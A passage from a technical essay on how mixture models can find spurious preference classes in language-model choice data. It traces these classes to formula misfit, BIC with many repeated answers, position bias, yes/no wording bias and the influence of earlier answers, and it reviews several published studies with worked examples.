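The wrong formula is therefore a bigger worry for choice data than tiny clusters, which hardly affect an effective count. The wrong formula can produce large classes, like the one with 29% of the weight in the example of A, B and C.

### Splitting one group of test-takers in two

Educational testing is the closest precedent, because its simplest model is a Bradley–Terry model in which each comparison is between a person and a question. In this model, called the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is the logistic function of the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The two-parameter model also lets questions differ in discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The three-parameter model adds a chance of guessing correctly. A mixture Rasch model has several classes of people, each with its own list of question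 difficulties.

In *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011) applied a mixture Rasch model to a statewide test that its makers had scaled with a one-class, three-parameter model. The mixture model split the test-takers into several classes. To test whether the Rasch formula could cause this split, Alexeev and colleagues simulated answers from a single class under the two-parameter model. The mixture Rasch model again needed more than one class to fit the answers.

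*xiaoxue's review*, Kuang's seminar summary of the paper, describes the simulations, which began with tests of 10 or 30 questions and 600, 1,500 or 3,000 people. A further set used 30 questions and 4,000 to 8,000 people, with one to ten of the questions made steeper than the Rasch model allows. One very steep question was enough to create a second class when the sample was large.

A single question can produce spurious classes if its success rate rises faster with ability than one Rasch curve permits. A mixture model can fit this steep rise by putting most of the abler people in a class for which the question is easy and most of the less able in a class for which it is hard. The classes then look like two kinds of test-taker, although everyone answers by the same rule.

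In *Xuelan's review*, from the same seminar, Qiu reports that removing badly fitting questions from the real test reduced the number of classes from three to two. The measure was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The BIC was 99,790 for two classes and 99,795 for three, and Qiu reasonably asked whether such a small difference is convincing.

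Mixture models can also find false classes when the questions fit the Rasch model perfectly, because the software usually assumes that abilities within a class follow a normal curve and people's abilities may not. Sen (2014), in *Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality*, simulated one-class Rasch data with five distributions of ability and compared one-class and two-class models. The table shows how often BIC correctly selected one class in 50 simulated data sets.

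| Distribution of ability | 10 questions, 600 people | 10 questions, 2,000 people | 28 questions, 600 people | 28 questions, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49 | 39 | 50 | 50 |
| Flattened | 47 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Skewed | 41 | 22 | 50 | 50 |
| Uniform | 3 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Two humps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform row shows the effect of sample size most clearly. With 28 questions, BIC was right 49 times out of 50 for 600 people and never for 2,000, with nothing else changed. In the last row, the data do contain two groups of people, but they differ only in ability. Every question has the same difficulty for both groups, so the extra class is still spurious.

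Adding parameters to the model helped, but not always. When Sen generated and fitted two-humped data with the two-parameter model, BIC chose one class in at least 49 of 50 data sets under every condition. Some of the misfit still moved into the estimated discriminations, whose typical error was 1.5 to 1.8, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 for normal abilities. For skewed abilities with 28 questions and 2,000 people, however, BIC was right only 24 times. Lee (2012) found in *The Impact of Missing Data on the Dichotomous Mixture IRT Models* that missing data also cause spurious classes.

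### When more answers change the verdict

BIC shows how the number of answers can decide the number of classes:

BIC = −2 × ln(likelihood) + d × ln N

Here d is the number of free parameters and N the number of observations. For 50 options, a second Bradley–Terry class adds 49 scores and one weight, or 50 parameters. If it improves the fit by 0.002 nats (units of natural logarithm) per answer, the two-class model gives the observed answers a probability about 0.2% higher on average. For a nearly even pair, correcting an error of three percentage points in the predicted winning rate is enough to produce this gain.

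The two-class model is selected when 2 × 0.002 × N is greater than 50 × ln N, which happens at about 149,000 answers. Asking about each of 1,225 pairs once in each of the eight combinations of prompt and order that Chawla and colleagues used yields 9,800 answers.

| Times each question is asked | Answers | Reward for better fit | Penalty for 50 parameters | BIC prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,800 | 39 | 460 | one class |
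| 15 | 147,000 | 588 | 595 | one class |
| 16 | 156,800 | 627 | 598 | two classes |
| 100 | 980,000 | 3,920 | 690 | two classes |

One more round of identical questions changes the number of classes BIC selects from one to two, although the language model has not changed. If a third class improves the fit by a further 0.0005 nats per answer, BIC will add it once there are about 671,000 answers.

BIC works much better when the one-class formula is exactly right. An extra class can then fit only chance fluctuations, and the total gain in fit from these hardly grows with the number of answers, so the rising penalty outweighs it. When the formula is wrong, an extra class improves the fit by the same amount with every new answer, and the total gain eventually exceeds any penalty that grows only logarithmically.

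Studies of people rarely collect enough data to produce many spurious classes in this way. Sen and Cohen (2022), in *The Impact of Sample Size and Various Other Factors on Estimation*, report a median of 1,000 respondents across 101 applications of mixture models to test and questionnaire data. A researcher can collect a million answers from a language model by running a script.

Surveying more people tells a researcher more about the population, but repeating one prompt to a model reduces only the sampling error and leaves any quirk of the wording or labels in place. After enough repeats, the researcher knows 9,800 probabilities almost perfectly and is testing whether a simple formula reproduces them to several decimal places, which it almost certainly does not.

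Counting every repeat in N therefore overstates the independent evidence about classes. *The Impact of Test and Sample Characteristics on Model Selection* (Sen and Cohen, 2020) describes a similar problem with nested data, such as pupils within schools, where ignoring the groups makes mixture models less accurate. In choice data, answers are nested within prompts and prompts within pairs. A researcher who reads the probabilities directly from the language model, as Wasson and colleagues did, has no natural N.

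If the number of classes found rises with the number of repeats, some of them may be spurious. But a real class that is rare, or that differs only slightly from the others, also takes many answers to detect.

### What better prediction can establish

A held-out test, like the one Chawla and colleagues ran, can show whether a model has fit chance fluctuations. It can't rule out classes that come from misfit, because misfit is systematic and recurs in the held-out answers. In the example of A, B and C, the two-class model predicts new answers better by about 0.009 nats per answer, even though there is only one ranking.

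Holding out whole pairs is a stricter test, but it does not solve the problem. If a language model never picks any option much more than 85% of the time, a single Bradley–Terry ranking will predict too high a probability for the favored option in every lopsided pair, including held-out pairs. Adding a second class that scores all options equally makes these predictions lower and more accurate. Chaumeny and colleagues describe the same trade-off for mixtures in general, where the estimate of the overall distribution can become arbitrarily good while the number of components is too high.

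Better prediction by the two-class model is therefore evidence against the one-class model it was compared with, but not against every account with a single preference. For example, a language model might follow one ranking but choose at random in 29% of its answers. Within every pair, each option would then win as often as in a mixture where one class follows that ranking and another, with no preferences, supplies 29% of the answers. No number of held-out answers from separate conversations can distinguish these two accounts. Several answers from each conversation could help, but only if the class stays the same throughout a conversation while the random choices occur independently from one answer to the next.

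## How can answer order turn one preference into two?

When a language model chooses between two options, one of them has to come first. Many language models lean towards an option because of where it stands in the list, a tendency known as position bias. The simplest way to describe it is to add a position term b to the utility gap u between A and B. The chance of picking A is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(u + b))) if A comes first, and

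1 / (1 + exp(−(u − b))) if A comes second.

A positive b favours the first option and a negative b favours the second. Suppose that u is 0.5 and b is 1.5. Without the bias, the language model would pick A 62% of the time. With it, the language model picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 27% of the time when A comes second. (The scores and biases in this example and the ones that follow are invented to show the arithmetic, and don't come from any study.)

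Suppose a researcher asks about A and B four times in each conversation, always putting A first in half of the conversations and B first in the other half. All four answers will agree in 45% of the conversations. If a single chooser had the same 57.5% chance of answering A every time, matching the overall share of A answers, all four would agree in only 14%. A mixture model that treats each conversation as one respondent will fit the extra agreement with two equally common classes, one with a utility gap of 2 in favour of A and the other with a gap of 1 in favour of B.

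The mixture model correctly finds two groups of conversations, but the researcher created them by varying the answer order, and the language model has the same mild preference for A in both. Comparing class membership with the recorded order shows this immediately. Without that record, the two classes look like a real disagreement about A and B.

### What balancing repairs

The usual remedy is to show every pair equally often in both orders and average the two choice rates. In the example, the average is 57.5%, which correctly puts A ahead but implies a utility gap of 0.3 instead of 0.5. If every pair has the same b, the averaged rate always rises with the utility gap, so the ranking is preserved and the averaged rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

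The balanced win rates no longer follow the Bradley–Terry curve, though. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the order bias b is 3 for every pair. After balancing, A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C 87% of the time. From the first two rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts about 75% for the third. Two equally common Bradley–Terry classes can fit all three rates exactly, one ranking A above C above B and the other ranking B above A above C. A researcher might conclude that the language model has two conflicting preferences about B, even though it has one ranking and a constant bias, and the questions are perfectly balanced. Extra classes appear in test data for the same reason, when the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

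Balancing can fail more badly if the bias differs from pair to pair. Suppose the scores are 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, with a bias of 3 on the pair A–C and none on the other two. The balanced rates are 73% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 59% for A over C. The strong rule requires A to beat C at least 73% of the time, so the 59% rate falls short by more than 14 points. Some mixture of rankings reproduces all three rates, although the language model has only one ranking.

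Averaging percentages causes this violation, and averaging log odds removes it. A's log odds against C are 4.5 when A comes first and −1.5 when it comes second. Their average is 1.5, the true utility gap, which corresponds to A being chosen 82% of the time and satisfies the strong rule. Buchanan and Foster (2026) corrected for position this way in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Chawla and colleagues describe an "order-symmetrized" version of their data that averages percentages, so it would not remove a violation like this one.

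Averaging log odds can fail when there are few answers. If A wins ten times out of ten in one order, its estimated log odds are infinite. The researcher therefore needs either many answers in each order or direct access to the language model's probabilities. Buchanan and Foster had that access for seven open-weight models.

### When a fixed order creates the violation

Another safeguard is to analyse each order separately, as Chawla and colleagues did in their transitivity test. They numbered the items and always put the lower-numbered item of each pair first in one condition and second in the other. This keeps the two orders from mixing, but the bias remains in the data and now favours some items over others.

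For example, three items numbered 1, 2 and 3 might have scores of 0, 0 and 1.5, with a constant bias of 1 towards whichever option comes first. If the lower-numbered item always comes first, item 3 beats item 1 62% of the time, and item 1 beats item 2 73% of the time, although items 1 and 2 have equal scores. Item 3 should therefore beat item 2 at least 73% of the time, but it does so only 62% of the time. With balanced orders, item 3 would beat each of the others 77% of the time and items 1 and 2 would tie, so the violation here comes from the fixed order, even though fixing the order was meant as a control.

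A stronger bias can even produce a cycle. With the earlier scores of 4, 2 and 0, a bias of 3, and the lower-scoring option always shown first, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each 73% of the time. A single ranking combined with a constant bias can therefore produce a pattern of majorities that no single ranking of three options could produce on its own.

Chawla and colleagues numbered their cities from largest to smallest and their isotopes from longest-lived to shortest-lived. One of their two order conditions therefore always put the smaller city first, much as in the cycle above. A constant order bias can't fully explain their results on cities, because if a language model ranks the cities correctly, the bias breaks the strong rule in only one of the two conditions, and they found excess violations in both. The jokes and the Moral Machine characters have no correct order, so a constant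 bias could produce violations in both conditions for those items.

### How strong the bias is, and where

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three language models to choose between paint colours for a child's room and between résumés for four professions. They sorted the options into four quality tiers and compared pairs from the same tier in which neither option won consistently. At a sampling temperature of 0, all three models picked the same position at least 98% of the time for every colour pair. At a temperature of 1, where a model draws answers according to their unaltered probabilities, the bias was weaker but still large. The table shows how often each model took the first colour. Yin and colleagues added Claude 4 Sonnet to test a newer and larger model.

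| Language model | Ideal colours | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

If the two colours are equally good, a rate of 98% corresponds to a b of about 3.9, so a bias of 3 is plausible. The direction of the bias changes with quality. The language models tended to take the first of two good colours and the second of two poor ones, although they switched at different points. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini always took the first of two résumés in the best tier and the second of two in the weakest. Yin and colleagues suggest that a language model may compare each option with an implicit standard learned in training, but they concede that this doesn't easily explain their results with three options, where GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0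 always chose the middle one of three plain colours.

A bias that changes direction is hard to spot in a summary. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B each took the first colour in roughly 60% of all comparisons, which looks mild. This kind of bias is also more likely to be mistaken for a difference in taste. If the order stays fixed throughout a conversation, the resulting class will favour whichever good colours came first and whichever poor colours came second, so a researcher looking for a class that always picks the first option won't find one.

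Yin and colleagues also tested whether position decides only when a language model has no preference. They gave the models each pair 600 times at temperature 1, 300 times in each order. The models chose one option significantly more than half of the time in eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of the twelve résumé pairs. In most of those eight colour pairs, the preferred colour won only 54% to 56% of the time, but Llama 3 8B chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. Yin and colleagues call such preferences fragile because they exist but order can override them.

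With a preference for A of u = 0.5 and a bias toward the first option of b = 1.5, a language model that always gives its most probable answer will pick whichever option comes first. Data balanced across the two orders will then show an exact tie, even though the model prefers A. If the model instead samples from its answer probabilities, it will pick A 57.5% of the time. An answer that depends entirely on position is therefore weak evidence that the model is indifferent.

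Buchanan and Foster measured the position term more directly. They asked twelve language models to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. For the open-weight models, they read the logits, the scores behind the answers, instead of sampling. The fitted position term ranged from 1.38 in favour of the first option for Qwen 3 14B to 0.57 in favour of the second for Gemma 4 31B. The first option was always labelled A, so this term combines a bias for the position with any bias for the letter. They report that randomly chosen labels made no meaningful difference, which suggests that most of the term is due to position.

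These figures are averages over particular sets of pairs and can change a lot with a different set. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option by 0.30 on the pairs in the main analysis, but favoured the second by an average of about 0.99 over ten random selections of pairs. The bias can also be far stronger when the options differ only in their order. Buchanan and Foster offered each language model pairs of identical portfolios and scored how evenly it treated them. For Qwen 3 14B, the score implies an average bias of at least 7.7, compared with 1.38 on ordinary pairs.

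To see whether the bias changed choices, they swapped the two portfolios in each pair and counted how often a language model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs that the fitted model rated as equally good. The paper's main text says that language models show the bias only when the portfolios are identical, so it has no economic consequence. The 14% result contradicts this, because those portfolios differed and their order determined which one the language model bought.

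Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, estimate position bias by giving a language model many multiple-choice prompts with no meaningful content and recording which positions it picks. They also found that Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on factual questions fell from 67% to 53% when they moved the correct answers to positions it seldom chose. Content-free prompts are a sensible way to test whether a bias exists, but subtracting one estimate from every pair would leave much of the bias in place, because it changes with the options and can even reverse direction.

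Of the two invented violations, the one that a fixed order creates seems quite plausible. It needs only a constant bias of about 1, within the range that Buchanan and Foster found, and a numbering that doesn't follow the ranking.

The violation that remains after balancing is less plausible because it requires a strong bias on the pair with the largest utility gap and none on the closer pairs. Most of Buchanan and Foster's open-weight models had a stronger bias between identical portfolios than on ordinary pairs. The violation is more plausible if the bias of 3 applies to both pairs that include C. B then beats C only 52% of the time, the other two rates stay at 73% and 59%, and the violation remains. The quality effect could produce this if A and B are near the point where the bias changes direction and C is poor enough to trigger a strong lean towards the second option. But Yin and colleagues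 measured the bias only between options of similar quality, so it is a guess that a mixed pair such as A and C would behave this way.

### Do larger models and reasoning remove it?

The three main models in Yin and colleagues' study were small and are now old. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They used MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and put the correct answer in the same position for every question, first A, then B, C and D. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions. In the second column, the prompt told the model to think step by step before answering.

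| Language model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger size and step-by-step reasoning both reduce position bias substantially. The table supports the conclusion about reasoning better than the one about size. For direct answers, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had nearly twice the gap of the 8-billion-parameter version, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than its predecessor. Step-by-step prompts reduced the gap for six of the eight models, but with these prompts GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English. Li and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length before answering, and found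 that they had almost no position bias.

All of these questions have right answers, so the results are limited as evidence about preferences. When a language model scores the correct option far above the others, even a considerable position bias doesn't change its choice. The same thing happened with Buchanan and Foster's portfolios when one was better in every respect. A capable language model may therefore show almost no position bias on MMLU and still choose by position between two jokes it rates as equally funny. Claude 4 Sonnet is consistent with this, since its bias on colours was at least as lopsided as that of the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku in three of the four tiers.

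Reasoning may also work differently when there is no right answer. Buchanan and Foster asked four of their smaller language models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, and the position term grew for all four. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and for Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.30 in favour of the first option to 1.14 in favour of the second.

Part of this growth reflects scale, because reasoning generally made the language models respond more strongly to the portfolios as well. Dividing the position term by the weight on expected return adjusts for this. After that adjustment, being listed first affected Llama 3.1 8B's choices as much as about 4.5 extra percentage points of expected annual return without reasoning, and about 14 with it. The ratio also rose for the other three models. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise a choice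 that position has already influenced.

The two studies need not conflict. Reasoning can lead a language model to the correct answer on a test, so that position no longer affects its choice, but there is no correct trade-off between risk and return for it to reach. Extended reasoning training might also help with preferences as it did with facts. Buchanan and Foster's results don't settle this, because they used only a prompt, on small language models.

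### The dispute over *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders. Critics online later pointed out that in several cases the order of the options predicted a language model's answer better than their content did. The critics accepted that pooling controls for order. But they thought the preferences must be weak if such a trivial feature could outweigh them, and that the study might not be measuring what it set out to measure.

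One reply was that order is another source of the noise that the Thurstonian model estimates, and that this noise falls as language models get larger. Mazeika's team added an appendix arguing instead that order effects are a way some language models express indifference. If a language model always answers "A" when it is indifferent, the data pooled across both orders will show a 50% split, which is the right result.

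The noise argument holds if the order is random for each question and the bias is the same for every pair. The position term then adds b to the gap half of the time and subtracts it the other half, which is noise with two possible values instead of a bell-shaped distribution. The term stops being noise if its size depends on the pair, or if the order stays the same throughout a conversation, because then it pushes every answer about a pair in the same direction.

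The argument from indifference fits most of what Buchanan and Foster observed, since position decided 42% of the choices between equally good portfolios and none where one was clearly better. But it is too strong as a general rule. Yin and colleagues found preferences, mostly slight, behind answers that had seemed to depend only on position. Pooling the two orders can also make a clear preference look weak when the position bias is strong. With a utility gap of 2 and a bias of 3, the preferred option is chosen 63% of the time in the pooled data, compared with 88% without bias.

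Mazeika and colleagues report that the favoured option of a pair won 90.3% of the time on average in GPT-4o's pooled answers. If position alone had decided a pair, each option would have won exactly half of the time. For the average to reach 90.3%, position could have decided at most about 19% of the pairs, even if the favoured option won every time in the rest. So the critics' suggestion that order dominates the preferences can't be right for GPT-4o, although it may be right for less decisive language models.

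This defence works better for the ranking than for any classes found in the same data. Order effects mostly change the choice rates for closely matched pairs, and errors in those rates have little effect on a ranking of 500 outcomes. A mixture model is more vulnerable to these errors because it infers extra classes from small departures from a single curve.

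## Can wording or an earlier answer make one model look like several respondents?

A researcher can compare both orders of two options but can't test every possible wording. Researchers usually write a few templates and put every pair of options into each one, as Chawla and colleagues did with their four prompt versions. If an analyst then treats each template as a respondent who has answered the whole questionnaire, and the wording affects the answers, the classes will follow the templates.

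Suppose a language model slightly prefers A to B, with a utility gap of 0.5, and also has a bias of 1 on the same scale towards answering "no". These numbers are invented, like those in the later examples. One template asks "Is B better than A?" A "no" here counts as choosing A, so the bias raises the gap to 1.5 and the model chooses A 82% of the time. The other template asks "Is A better than B?" A "no" now counts as choosing B, so the gap falls to −0.5 and the model chooses A only 38% of the time. The answers to the two templates therefore look as if they came from two respondents with opposite preferences.

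If each conversation uses a single template, a mixture model will find two classes of conversation, just as it did when the answer order stayed fixed. Averaging the log odds also recovers the gap of 0.5 here, but only because these two questions are exact opposites, and most paraphrases have no opposite.

A change of wording creates classes only when it favours some options over others, or favours one of the answer words. If a template raises the scores of all options equally, the gaps between them stay the same, and so do the choices. Like position bias, wording matters less when preferences are strong. With a gap of 4 instead of 0.5, the same two templates give 99% and 95%. The two apparent respondents would therefore agree where the language model has a clear preference and differ where the options are close, as two people with similar values might.

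### How far a yes-or-no question moves the answer

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. Braun took questions about legal texts with two possible answers, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void, and put them to five language models in five wordings, a total of 37,975 question variations. The neutral wording offered both answers. The other four asked for a yes or no. One asked whether the clause is valid, one asked whether the model agrees that it is, one phrased this as "don't you agree", and one asked whether the model disagrees.

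The table shows how often each language model chose the first option ("valid", in this example) across the 3,394 English questions. It leaves out "don't you agree", because a "yes" to that question is ambiguous. In the last column, a "no" counts as choosing the first option.

| Language model | Neutral | "Is it …?" | "Do you agree …?" | "Do you disagree …?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
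| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

Braun concluded that in English the language models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The second and third columns fit this conclusion, but the last one doesn't. A "no" there is a vote for the first option, so a lean towards "no" should raise that option's share, but the share fell below the neutral figure for all five language models. Braun got the opposite result by comparing those "no" answers with the neutral answers for the second option, although "no" stood for the first. The counts fit better with a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. Position bias may also contribute, because the neutral question always named the first option first.

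Llama 3.3 70B chose the first option 52% of the time in one wording and 8% in another. These questions have right answers, so values cannot explain the difference. Whatever the exact cause, an analyst who treated each wording as a separate respondent would find two very different respondents.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports a cleaner test on newer language models. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million separate calls. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action and others asked whether it opposed the action, so a consistent model should say yes to one version and no to the other. Huang also varied which answer word came first, and in further prompts replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

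Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest lean, 0.91 towards "no" on a scale where 1 is the maximum, with 0.70 due to the word itself and 0.21 due to its position. (For this model, Huang could decode fewer complete sets of answers than planned.) The model usually said no when asked whether it approved of breaking a moral rule for the greater good, and also when asked whether it opposed doing so. If each wording counted as a separate respondent, the first would look like a strict rule-follower and the second like a committed utilitarian.

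Huang's results follow the same pattern as the worked example. On dilemmas where a language model was close to undecided, it answered very differently under the two wordings, but its answers matched where it had a clear view. Huang fitted the results with a logistic curve that shifts in opposite directions for the two wordings.

Asking the question both ways does not always expose the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning leaned by only 0.08 in the yes-or-no comparison, but with neutral labels it favoured whichever label stood for the affirmative verdict, by 0.42. In the yes-or-no questions, a pull towards affirming may have cancelled a pull away from the word "yes". Huang found at least one statistically significant bias in each of the 23 model settings tested. With so many biases measured per setting, chance alone would produce some significant results, but not biases as large as 0.42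 or 0.70.

No standard correction is likely to work for every language model. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports that plain questions made models lean towards "no" in every combination of model and language, with an average difference of 22 percentage points between the two wordings. Adding a negation to the question reversed the lean in 19 of 48 combinations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 language models on 14,320 short logic problems and found that most favoured one answer regardless of the logic, some "yes" and others "no".

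### Paraphrases, instructions and role-play

The wordings so far all ask for the same judgement, so a consistent language model should answer them all the same way. Other changes alter the question itself, so different answers may both be right. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) draw this distinction in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a study of everyday conflicts. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, used one language model to rewrite them in eleven ways, and asked four other models who was at fault. They counted how often a rewrite changed the verdict across 129,156 judgements.

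Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than the language models' disagreement with themselves when they judged the original post several times, which averaged 8.3%. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Much of this seems to come from style, because the posts were already in the first person, and a new first-person version without the forum's jargon still changed 21.3% of verdicts. (The paper also mentions fitting the instructions to each format, which could account for part of the change.)

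A third group of rewrites added a remark, such as that most people the narrator had talked to thought the narrator had overreacted. These rewrites changed 10.8% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them separately from the others because the remark could count as evidence, and a judge who takes evidence into account is not being inconsistent.

A smaller test on 100 unaltered posts moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a language model receives before the conversation starts. This changed 22.5% of verdicts on average and 39% of GPT-4.1's. Yet GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when nothing changed, giving the same verdict all three times for 96% of posts. When a model answers steadily within each template but differently between templates, its answers look like those of two people with firm opinions.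 A consistent language model can therefore produce the most convincing spurious classes.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that changes to the instructions matter more than any rewriting of the story. Their figures do not quite allow that comparison. The smaller test used equal numbers of posts for four kinds of verdict, whereas in the full collection more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the hardest to change. The smaller test therefore contained more of the posts that flip easily. Even so, 39% is too far above GPT-4.1's own inconsistency for the choice of posts to be a likely explanation.

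Role-play instructions change more than the wording of a question. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) told a small language model, Phi-3-mini, to answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of a particular group, such as conservatives or Germans. The prompt asked for the responses that "someone from this demographic is likely to give", which is a question about the group, so the answers can be checked against survey data. A model that answers differently as a conservative and as a liberal has followed its instructions. Classes that match the assigned roles would describe how the model expects conservatives and liberals to answer, not two sets of preferences of its own.

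Williams and colleagues also reversed the answer scale for half of the samples, so that a list running from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" ran the other way. This should not affect the answers, but after the researchers converted them to a common scale, the mean answers for the two versions differed by about 0.20 of the scale's full range. Changing the role from conservative to liberal moved the mean by only 0.04 with the original scale and by 0.01 with the reversed one.

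This comparison probably understates the effect of the roles, because conservatives and liberals may differ in opposite directions on different questions, and averaging cancels those differences. Williams and colleagues also suspect that the scale had a strong effect partly because Phi-3-mini is small. Still, if a mixture model found two classes in such data, the direction of the scale would be a more likely cause than the political roles.

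A model may seem to change its preferences when only the question has changed. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles that language models endorse with their choices in specific scenarios. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases so that no single wording decided the result. For GPT-4.1, support for a principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general questions and the scenarios, and Gu and colleagues treat such differences as gaps between stated and revealed preferences. But one general question asks whether people value looks over money when choosing a partner, while the matching scenario says "You are Peter" and asks which of two women he likes. A model could answer that most people put money first and that Peter would choose the more attractive woman without contradicting itself, because the first answer is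 about people in general and the second is about one man.

### When the first answer becomes the class

Conversations with identical prompts can also diverge, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next question. Gu and colleagues warn that asking related questions in one chat can therefore bias the later answers.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how much one earlier answer affects a language model's next answer. The study covers 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters and 3,600 pairs of questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and then measured the probability of "Yes" for the second question. The two conversations differed only in that word, so it must have caused any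 difference in the probability.

On average, changing the first answer moved the probability of "Yes" to the next question by 9 percentage points in a typical language model. The average shift was between 6 and 22 points in 21 of the 22 models, and 71 points in the tiny Qwen3 0.6B. An earlier "Yes" did not always make the next "Yes" more likely. It did so for every pair of questions in Qwen3 0.6B, but for only 12% of pairs in a later release of Qwen3 4B, where it made "Yes" less likely for the rest.

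Armstrong then traced the effect inside the language models. Each layer represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. Armstrong subtracted the numbers that followed a "No" from those that followed a "Yes". The differences for unrelated questions shared a component, a single direction in the space of possible states. Removing that direction from a band of layers eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every language model, while removing a random direction left most of it in place.

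The influence of an earlier answer on later ones can produce latent classes that fit the data perfectly. Suppose a language model answers "Yes" to the first question half of the time. It then answers "Yes" to each later question with probability 73% if its first answer was "Yes" and 27% if it was "No", and the later answers don't affect one another. A two-class model reproduces these data exactly, with one class for conversations that began with "Yes" and the other for those that began with "No". Yet the language model had no leaning on any of the questions when each conversation began.

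The sequence of answers revealed the repeating chooser in the first section. It would also reveal this one if every question were the same, with 73% agreement against 61%. When the questions differ, the mixture model has a separate probability for each question in each class, so it can account for the discrepancy by setting the first question's probability to 100% in one class and 0% in the other.

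Those extreme values are a useful clue, but shuffling the questions for each conversation, which is normally good practice, removes it. With four shuffled questions, any two answers agree 67% of the time, just as they would with two equally common classes that say "Yes" 79% and 21% of the time. An analyst then needs the question order of every conversation to find the real cause. Discarding the first answer as a warm-up is worse, because two ordinary classes then fit the remaining answers exactly and the evidence of their origin is lost.

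The effects Armstrong measured are mostly much weaker than this. With a shift of 9 points centred on 50%, two later answers would agree 50.4% of the time, and it would take tens of thousands of conversations to detect this in one pair of questions. However, the average includes many questions that the language models answered very consistently. In about two thirds of the pairs, they gave the same answer to the second question at least 99% of the time when it was asked alone. Answers to less settled questions can shift more, and in a longer conversation every answer can influence the ones after it.

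The example also depends on the first answer varying. Armstrong supplied both answers, but a language model that says "Yes" 99% of the time will start nearly every conversation with the same answer. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) found that Qwen3 4B's answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 question pairs. First-answer classes are therefore most likely to appear when a conversation opens with a question the model could easily answer either way.

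Kang's work also rules out one way to tell a single chooser from several. When pollsters ask people two yes-or-no questions, the share who answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other tends to be the same in both orders, even if the order changes how many say "yes" to each question. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when that question came first and 57% when it followed the same question about Al Gore, but about 22% gave the two men different answers in each order. Kang proved that a single chooser satisfies this rule if it repeats its first answer with some fixed probability and otherwise answers each question independently. A mixture of respondents who each satisfy the rule also satisfies it, as long as both orders draw on the same mix, so answers that fit the rule could come from one respondent or several.

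### Does a state that begins in a conversation count as a preference?

Some classes that start with an earlier answer may still reflect separate preferences. Two conversations with the same prompt begin in the same state, apart from tiny numerical differences in the hardware. Anything that separates them later must come from text the language model has sampled since then, including any hidden reasoning. If only states that exist before the first answer counted as preferences, the definition alone would rule out a subagent that controls one of these conversations and not the other.

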